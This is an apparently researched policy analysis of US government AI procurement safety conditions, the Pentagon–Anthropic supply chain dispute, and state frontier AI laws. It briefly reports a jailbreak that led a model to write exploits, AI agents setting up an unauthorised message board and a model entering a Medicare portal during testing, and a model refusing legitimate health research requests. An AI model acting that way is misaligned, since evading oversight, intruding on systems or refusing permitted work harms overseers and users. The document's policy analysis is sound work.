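The more persuasive reply is that presidents can already use purchasing conditions for political ends. Trump issued his order on "woke AI" without any safety condition to build on, and a later president could do the same even if nobody ever adopted ARI's proposal, so rejecting a safety condition would not remove the danger. But the example condition would add a government decision on each release by a large developer that wants federal contracts. An official who could influence the evaluation could then delay a consumer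 product, whereas the Energy Department's clause lets an official who dislikes a model's answers stop paying for that model.

Public comment and litigation offer some protection. GSA's clause is much less political than it was in March because companies and civil rights groups objected. But GSA chose to ask for those comments, and the Energy Department's clause went into force without a similar round of comments. Companies can also use comments to weaken a sound safety test, as defence suppliers did with the CMMC rules.

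### The Fable 5 directive

A statute that gives officials direct power over models can be misused too. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to either model. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

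The trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had used to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's tests suggested that weaker models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls nearly three weeks later. By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI judged the new protection extremely strong. Anthropic also agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, share information about jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for joint research. Trump's executive order had made early access voluntary only ten days before the letter. Lutnick reserved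 the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not say which circumstances.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that the government improvised, and that its directive followed neither a systematic evaluation nor a finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models. Another company had reported the jailbreak to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similar to Fable 5, and asks whether the administration would have treated that model the same way or was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. He thinks the decision at least appeared political.

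His evidence on that point is suggestive at best. He bases his claim that the two models are similar on an article comparing them as coding tools, which shows little about how easily users can get past their safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 later that month, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, but Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Nobody outside the administration can tell whether the difference was justified, because officials published no standard for comparing the models. In August five senators asked the administration what standards it applied and how a company could challenge a restriction.

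The directive cut off private customers as well as agencies, which weakens the claim that contracts are an unusually dangerous tool. It doesn't show that every direct power is as dangerous, because officials used a general export law with no rules for judging AI models. Sexton wants mandatory vetting before release, but he concedes that the current administration or a future one could use its approval power for reasons other than safety.

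### Making a safety test harder to redirect

Congress could start by writing a statute that limits safety evaluations to a closed list of harms, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and forbids evaluators to score a model's political views. Officials would then need a new act of Congress to add "ideological content" to the list. ARI's proposal suggests that officials might later test for a model's ability to run influence operations. An administration could stretch that term to cover writing persuasive material for its opponents.

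A definition would protect the safety test but would not stop a president from imposing a separate political condition. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the power to set purchasing conditions, for example by barring agencies from refusing a model because of its viewpoint. Congress would still have to let agencies demand accurate answers, and people will disagree about whether some answers are inaccurate or only express a viewpoint.

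Published criteria would make unequal treatment easier to see. Tillipman accepts that officials must hide the test questions and attack methods, since developers would otherwise train models to pass, but she objects to hiding the standard. Officials could announce, for instance, that a model fails if it breaks into a simulated company network without help in more than one attempt in ten, and keep the network's design secret. If two models got the same score and officials refused only one, Congress and the courts could ask why.

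Choosing an evaluator is harder. CAISI has the most experience, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued the Fable 5 directive. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, which he considers too little to assess models systematically, and he wants at least $100 million. Without reliable test results, officials have more room to decide on other grounds.

Sexton describes an alternative, an independent verification organisation, which is a private auditor that the government licenses to check developers' safety claims. This would give the White House less direct control over testing, but the developers would pay the auditors, who might become too lenient. The FRONTIER Act also leaves the final decision with a political appointee, the Commerce Secretary, whom an auditor must tell within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could reduce both problems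 by having an independent board assign the auditors, pay them from a fee on all large developers, and make the first decision.

Developers would also need a right of appeal. Trump's order on "woke AI" and his June order on frontier models both state that they create no rights enforceable in court. Bid protests may be little help against a classified benchmark. An appeal would have to be quick. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, so a six-month review would have been useless to it. A statute could require written reasons within days, let judges see classified evidence in private, and make any refusal lapse unless officials renewed it with fresh findings. Sexton likewise wants decisions to have time limits and to be reversible where possible.

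Some of these protections would work in a contract. The Energy Department already gives sellers notice and time to correct a fault before it withholds payment, and an agency could publish its criteria without waiting for Congress.

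## The government as buyer and as judge of safety

Published criteria and notice periods protect a developer from an official who wants to misuse a safety condition, but they do less to stop an agency from relaxing one for an honest reason. Under the example condition, an agency would have to turn away a developer whose new models had not passed their evaluations, even if the agency wanted one of those models for urgent work. The official in charge has a reason to find a way to buy, because superiors will notice if a refusal delays a project, while nobody is likely to blame the purchase if the developer's next model helps someone break into a hospital's network.

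Agencies care about some kinds of safety because they suffer when their own software fails. But their officials are responsible first for the mission, and at the Pentagon delays can lead to deaths. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memorandum that put speed first because, as Tillipman quotes it, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. Officials working under that policy would find it hard to reject the best available model for failing a safety test.

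### Waivers, weaker tests and penalties

A buying agency can undermine a safety condition by waiving it, by weakening the test behind it, or by penalising suppliers for their own safeguards. A waiver leaves the rule in force but exempts a product that officials need. The Pentagon did something similar with its own security finding against Anthropic. It declared Claude a supply chain risk with immediate effect, yet required the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that some agencies also chose to use Anthropic's Mythos model despite the designation because they considered its help with cybersecurity critical. Those agencies may have been free to do so, since a California judge had already issued a preliminary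 ruling for Anthropic.

A waiver can be sensible, because replacing software during a war is dangerous. But agencies will want waivers most often for the most capable models, which are the ones that most need testing.

An agency that controls the test may be able to change it instead of issuing a waiver. If a military unit wanted a model that broke into a simulated network in two of ten attempts when the limit was one, officials could raise the limit to two, shorten the test, or run it only with the safeguards on. Outsiders would find this harder to detect than a waiver, especially if the results were secret. There is no public evidence that officials have softened an AI evaluation to help a purchase. The reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments would make such a change harder to detect, whatever the reason for the instruction.

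Penalizing a developer for its safeguards could do more damage than granting it a waiver, because a penalty gives every developer that hears of it a reason to be less careful. A waiver leaves the developer about as careful as before. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of a penalty for safeguards.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude for some time before it objected to them. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms, and allowed offensive cyber operations and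 the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term that let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

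In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different kinds of reasons for the two refusals. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. That is a testable claim about safety. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, although he also thought the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. An evaluation could measure that over-collection, but it could not show how much surveillance the law should permit.

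In his memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general rule by requiring all its contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads those words as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so a model trained to refuse some lawful military requests would also be unwelcome.

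In February a Pentagon spokesman denied that the department sought either of the uses Anthropic had refused, mass surveillance and weapons without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore largely about who decides which uses are allowed. Anthropic's terms would still forbid a use if government lawyers concluded that it was legal, whereas under "any lawful use" a new legal opinion could permit it immediately.

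### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

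Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business.

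The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. It relied on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which applies to the military, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which applies more widely across government. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and told other contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor.

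### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the designation, after a few days of negotiation. The published terms allowed "any lawful use" and addressed surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI said the contract locked in those laws and policies "as they exist today". Tillipman, working only from the published extracts, concluded that the arrangement left the Pentagon to interpret its own limits.

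After the user boycott and an open letter from OpenAI and Google employees in support of Anthropic, Altman published an amendment on 2 March. It rules out "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States. According to OpenAI, intelligence agencies within the Defense Department, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Tillipman questions the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks for everything about a foreign company and receives detailed profiles of its American employees, the Pentagon could say that it never set out to watch them.

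OpenAI's stronger protection is probably its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring it runs on its own cloud servers. Filters can stop a forbidden use as it happens, whereas a contractor that relies on contract terms usually has to complain afterwards. But nobody outside the deal knows what happens if a filter blocks something that "any lawful use" permits. Altman told staff that the government might put up with the safety stack if OpenAI's models were good enough. He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. If he was right, the Pentagon can reward looser safeguards by choosing between suppliers, without formally punishing anyone.

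### The finding of retaliation in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in a preliminary decision on 26 March and in a final one on 27 August.

Her final ruling rests largely on how little remained of the government's explanation. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might use hidden access to tamper with Claude after delivery. It later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect. That left the claim that the department could not trust the company, which it based partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The justification was four pages long, and officials wrote it after two of the three actions it was meant to support.

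A company claiming First Amendment retaliation must show that it spoke on a protected subject, that the government then harmed it, and that the speech was a cause of the harm. Lin found evidence of that cause in the government's behaviour. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential. Just after it, his department was still negotiating and told the company "we are very close here". By August the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with a supplier it had called a threat. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, because people who feared sabotage would not have acted this way.

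Lin also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand, misapplied section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. The government won on smaller points, including a claim about the separation of powers. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond choosing another one. According to the Cato Institute, she had said in her preliminary ruling that it was not her role to answer the wider questions about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lawful use. Cato thinks Congress should answer them.

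### The D.C. Circuit and the fear of failure in operations

The FASCSA case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, where the judges were more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April they declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

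On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised a "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had cited the unpredictability of AI as its reason for refusing autonomous weapons, but in this case that unpredictability counted against the company. At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

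According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It relied on evidence that Claude had turned down requests from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would breach its terms.

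The case depended largely on the wording of the statute, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must also involve malice, since it ends a list of hostile acts. The majority disagreed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis critical of the ruling, it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the Act as requiring malice.

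The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but held that the designation resulted from the company's refusal of a contract term, not from its public criticism. On the lack of a hearing, the majority accepted that war with Iran made the matter urgent and noted that Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards.

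The two courts contradict each other on why the Pentagon acted, but not on the statutes, because the majority accepted that section 3252 may require a bad motive that FASCSA does not. Both explanations may be partly true, with the failed negotiation starting the dispute and the public criticism making the punishment harsher. The majority's account fits the March order under FASCSA fairly well, since the order concerned Pentagon contracts, but it fits Hegseth's February announcement badly. The announcement would have forbidden contractors even from using Claude to write advertisements, which can't cause a military operation to fail.

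The evidence for the operational fear is thin. The refusals that the majority cited were apparently those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and Anthropic fixed the problem once it knew. The episode shows that safeguards built for the public can get in the way of legitimate health research, but it is much weaker evidence that a military version would stop working in battle.

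### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties filed a brief in support. According to MeriTalk, they pointed out that Hegseth announced his decision four days before making the formal finding, and called this "conclusion first and justification later".

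The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, backed the Pentagon. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. This is the Pentagon's best argument, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. According to Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, the institute also cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI when it opposed a rehearing. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to say less about risks.

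The government filed its reply on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court, as Foretek reports in the legal news service Law360. Full courts seldom grant requests for rehearing, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the odds are better than usual because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. By early December the court had not announced a decision.

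Neither side has changed its position. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid the use of Claude for weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That ban is much broader than the two restrictions in the California court's undisputed facts. He may have been describing older or commercial terms, but the site is a weak source and he gave no details there.

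For now, Anthropic's products remain barred from Pentagon contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order about contractors' private business. Steptoe notes that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the bar broadly.

### What the dispute shows about safety conditions

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued about limits on how a customer may use a model, whereas the example condition concerns tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody in the dispute claimed that Claude had failed such a test, and the Pentagon did not ask anyone to waive or soften one. The case therefore doesn't show that military buyers would refuse to enforce an evaluation by CAISI. Officials who resent a supplier's veto might be willing to accept a test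 that another part of the government runs.

The case does show that a large buyer will penalise a supplier's safeguards when they conflict with its mission, and that at least one appeals court will allow it. The former officials warn that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to its designation as a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff to a war zone without protection is now such a risk too. So far, no other company has received the same treatment over its safeguards.

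The conflict could affect the example condition if the evaluation rewards safeguards that a government buyer wants removed. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to write code for cyberattacks, and the model passes CAISI's evaluation partly for that reason. A military cyber unit then asks for a version without the refusals. If that version counts as a new model, it may fail the evaluation and make the developer ineligible for federal contracts. If it doesn't count, a developer could release a dangerous model by calling it a variant. The condition would need a separate route for military versions, with its own test and strict limits on who may use them.

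The D.C. Circuit's reasoning might also help a government that wanted to exclude developers whose models had not been tested for safety. If the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing a term the Pentagon considers essential to national security, that term could be a safety evaluation. But the ruling depends on a security statute and on deference to the military in wartime, so it offers little support for a condition on every agency's purchases. An administration with this power could also use it against safeguards, as the present one has.

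### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to license its reactors for safety. The AEC's five commissioners were also responsible for nuclear weapons.

The AEC tried to solve the problem internally. In 1961 it had its regulatory staff report directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran its development programmes. Critics were not satisfied. At long hearings on reactors' emergency cooling systems, which began in 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories expressed doubts about the agency's safety rules. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and development and weapons work went to an agency that later became part of the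 Department of Energy.

The AEC's conflict of interest was in one respect worse than a purchasing agency's, because the AEC wanted a whole industry to succeed. An agency with five possible suppliers loses little if one fails a test. But an agency that depends on a single supplier, as military commanders reportedly depended on Claude early in 2026, is closer to the AEC's position.

The split also had limits. Much of the NRC's first staff came from the AEC, and the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived. The NRC also got no general authority over naval reactors or weapons plants, which the government continued to oversee itself. A civilian AI evaluator could have a similar gap in its authority if Congress exempted military models.

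### Separating the evaluator from the buyer

The equivalent step for AI would be to give the evaluation to an office that doesn't buy models for its own missions. CAISI fits this description better than the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered frontier models under the June order. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and gathers foreign intelligence partly by hacking other countries' computers. It would therefore see a model that is very good at hacking as both a danger and a useful tool. Its officials might want to keep such a model available, or not disclose what it can do.

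The NSA knows things about attackers that CAISI doesn't, so excluding it would make the cyber tests worse. It could supply threat information and help design the tests, while CAISI sets the pass mark and decides who has met it. CAISI has its own reasons to be friendly to developers. Its testing depends on their cooperation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes its role as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

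ARI also proposes recusal rules. Reviewers from a government body would step aside from evaluating a company while that body was in a lawsuit, a contract dispute or an enforcement action with it. The rule would have barred Pentagon staff from evaluating Anthropic's models during their dispute. But because it applies only during a dispute, it restrains officials who are hostile to a company and not those who badly want its product. It could also remove the only competent evaluator. If the Commerce Department were in an enforcement action against a developer, and the rule treated the whole department as one body, CAISI's staff would have to withdraw.

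Private assessors would be further from the agencies' needs. Tillipman would have CAISI accredit them, and Amodei called in June for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. These assessors could have conflicts of interest, because developers may be paying them and many qualified firms also sell services to the Pentagon. An assessor with a large defence contract might hesitate to fail a model that the military wanted. Accreditation rules could require assessors to disclose such work and bar them from assessing a model for an agency that is also their client.

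ARI would supplement the Government Accountability Office's audits with periodic classified reports to Congress, which puts this check outside the executive branch. Auditors could see patterns across purchases. If the Pentagon granted nine waivers in a year and eight went to models that had failed the cyber test, Congress could ask whether the condition still had any effect. However, an audit comes after the purchase, and the committees that oversee the military may want the capability as much as the generals do.

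| Remedy | Against waivers | Against weaker tests | Against penalties for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator outside the buying agency | Little, if the agency can still make exceptions | Strong | None |
| Recusal during disputes | None | Only if the reviewers are hostile to the company | Keeps the dispute out of the evaluation, but not out of contracts |
| Accredited private assessors | None | Moderate, depending on who pays them | None |
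| Audit by Congress | Moderate, after the purchase | Moderate, if auditors see the results | Some, by exposing officials' reasons |

An outside evaluator would also need control of waivers, or at least the right to publish its objection to each one. Preventing agencies from penalizing developers for their safeguards would require a separate rule, because even a fully independent test would not have prevented Anthropic's designation. Lin's distinction suggests a rule under which an agency could buy from someone else if it disliked a developer's limits, but could not use a security designation to stop other contractors from dealing with that developer unless it had evidence of sabotage or foreign control. The Pentagon would object that a contractor's product can fail in battle because of a model inside it. A narrower rule could let it ban the model from specified military systems without restricting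 the contractor's other work.

### Regulators in the same government

Direct regulation has a milder form of the same problem. A regulator in the Commerce Department would not need the model for its own work, so no project there would fall behind if the model failed the safety test. But the Commerce secretary answers to the president, as the defence secretary does, and a president who wanted a model for a war could press for a quick approval. EFF argues that the present administration has mostly cut AI rules to win a race to develop frontier models, while singling out one company for heavy sanctions. If that is right, both the rule cuts and the sanctions came from the White House, and moving the test to another department would change little.

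An independent commission would be only somewhat better protected. NRC commissioners serve fixed terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. Even so, President Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025, a month after ordering the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

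## State purchasing rules and state frontier AI laws

State officials do not answer to the president. Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, and state and local agencies have been writing terms for the AI they buy. The laws deal with catastrophic risk, while the purchasing terms deal almost entirely with the government's own use of AI.

### Three frontier laws with one threshold

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties begin a year later. All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning towards the total. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from affiliates and from all sources counts,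 so Meta would pass the threshold on advertising revenue alone, whereas ARI's test counts only revenue from AI.

A company that only hosts another developer's model, or builds products on it, is not a frontier developer under the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If Palantir sells a product built on Claude, the law's duties therefore still fall on Anthropic. The state needs no flow-down clause to reach Anthropic, because the law binds it directly.

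AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, sets out the pattern that the other two states followed. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if so, and how it secures unreleased weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new model.

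No official has to approve the release, and the developer sets its own danger thresholds, so the example condition would require much more at the point of release than any of the three laws. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

The laws require more before a model is released. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the company must explain how it reviews those risks before using a model extensively in-house. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their internal-use assessments.

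### Which incidents the states would hear about

The reporting duty covers only a "critical safety incident", which has to involve death or injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not normally have to be reported.

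The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it counted as deception. It arguably did, because OpenAI's agents had set up an unauthorised message board. The state laws exempt deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. This exemption is narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes incidents in structured testing generally. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal is a weaker case, since the model seems to have been searching for answers, not hiding from OpenAI. As under the AI Kill Switch Act, reports would go to officials, not to the organisation whose systems the model entered.

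### Bargaining in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines. Negotiation can narrow a statute, much as it narrowed GSA's clause.

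The amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office's power to make rules may matter more, because it can consider new reporting requirements without another act of the legislature.

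Illinois restored the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor examines unredacted documents and the developer's internal controls, then reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

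This audit requirement comes closer than anything else in American law to the outside checks that safety groups want, but the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and met its publication duties. A developer whose framework promises little would still get a clean report if it complied. The Act also entitles state officials only to a version of the report with the permitted redactions, so they may never see the passages about security or trade secrets.

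Illinois also complicates the claim that purchasing conditions are faster than legislation. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that senators filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill took eight weeks from the first amendment to signature, compared with seven and a half months for GSA's clause. However, GSA's clause applied to new solicitations within three weeks of the final text, while the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The Illinois bill also moved quickly because it had nearly unanimous support, which Congress has not had on AI.

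| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency accepts |
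| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First official report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Only California has had time to enforce its law, and outsiders cannot yet judge how well it has done so. Developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records act, and the first official summary will combine them without naming companies. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits should ease that problem, since California officials will also be able to read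 anything an auditor publishes about a developer.

The fines are small for the largest companies; Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws probably work more through embarrassment, private lawsuits that cite a broken promise, and the habits of compliance departments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because developers will run their models in all three states anyway. Supporters of purchasing conditions hope those conditions will spread in the same way, but the state laws do not depend on a developer wanting the government's business.

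A federal contract can still weaken SB 53, because the Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A Pentagon clause that forbade a developer to disclose how it tested a military model could therefore override part of California's reporting duty, at least for that model. California and New York may also let a developer meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule or guidance document. GSA's clause would not qualify, since it concerns incidents that put government data at risk, but a federal purchasing condition with an equivalent incident-reporting duty might.

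### What states and cities ask of their suppliers

Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026, a month after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The order gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), contrasted the order with the Trump administration's "contracting missteps".

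According to Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), vendors would have to attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, against harmful bias, and against violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance. Officials could add to this list, but it does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or testing before release. Pillsbury thinks a false attestation could expose a company to liability under California's False Claims Act.

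The order also requires officials to recommend ways to keep the state from contracting with companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. If a federal agency labels a company a supply chain risk, California's chief information security officer reviews the finding. If the officer concludes that it is improper, state agencies would get guidance confirming that they can keep buying from the company. California is thus using its purchasing rules to soften a federal penalty for a developer's safeguards.

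Lawyers disagree about how much effect the order will have. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest", and Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts. Pillsbury expects broad effects on companies' AI policies nationally or even globally because California buys so much technology. The more modest view fits the text better, since the order asks for recommendations and binds no vendor until the state writes those recommendations into its contracts.

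Local governments have moved further on contract wording. The GovAI Coalition, led by the city of San José, had more than 150 member agencies when it released a set of templates in March 2024. Polsky and Doty describe them in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (2024); Doty worked for San José on AI. A vendor fills in an AI FactSheet, which covers training and testing data, performance and bias. Standard clauses require the vendor to keep the sheet accurate, explain how the system produces its outputs and show that it manages bias.

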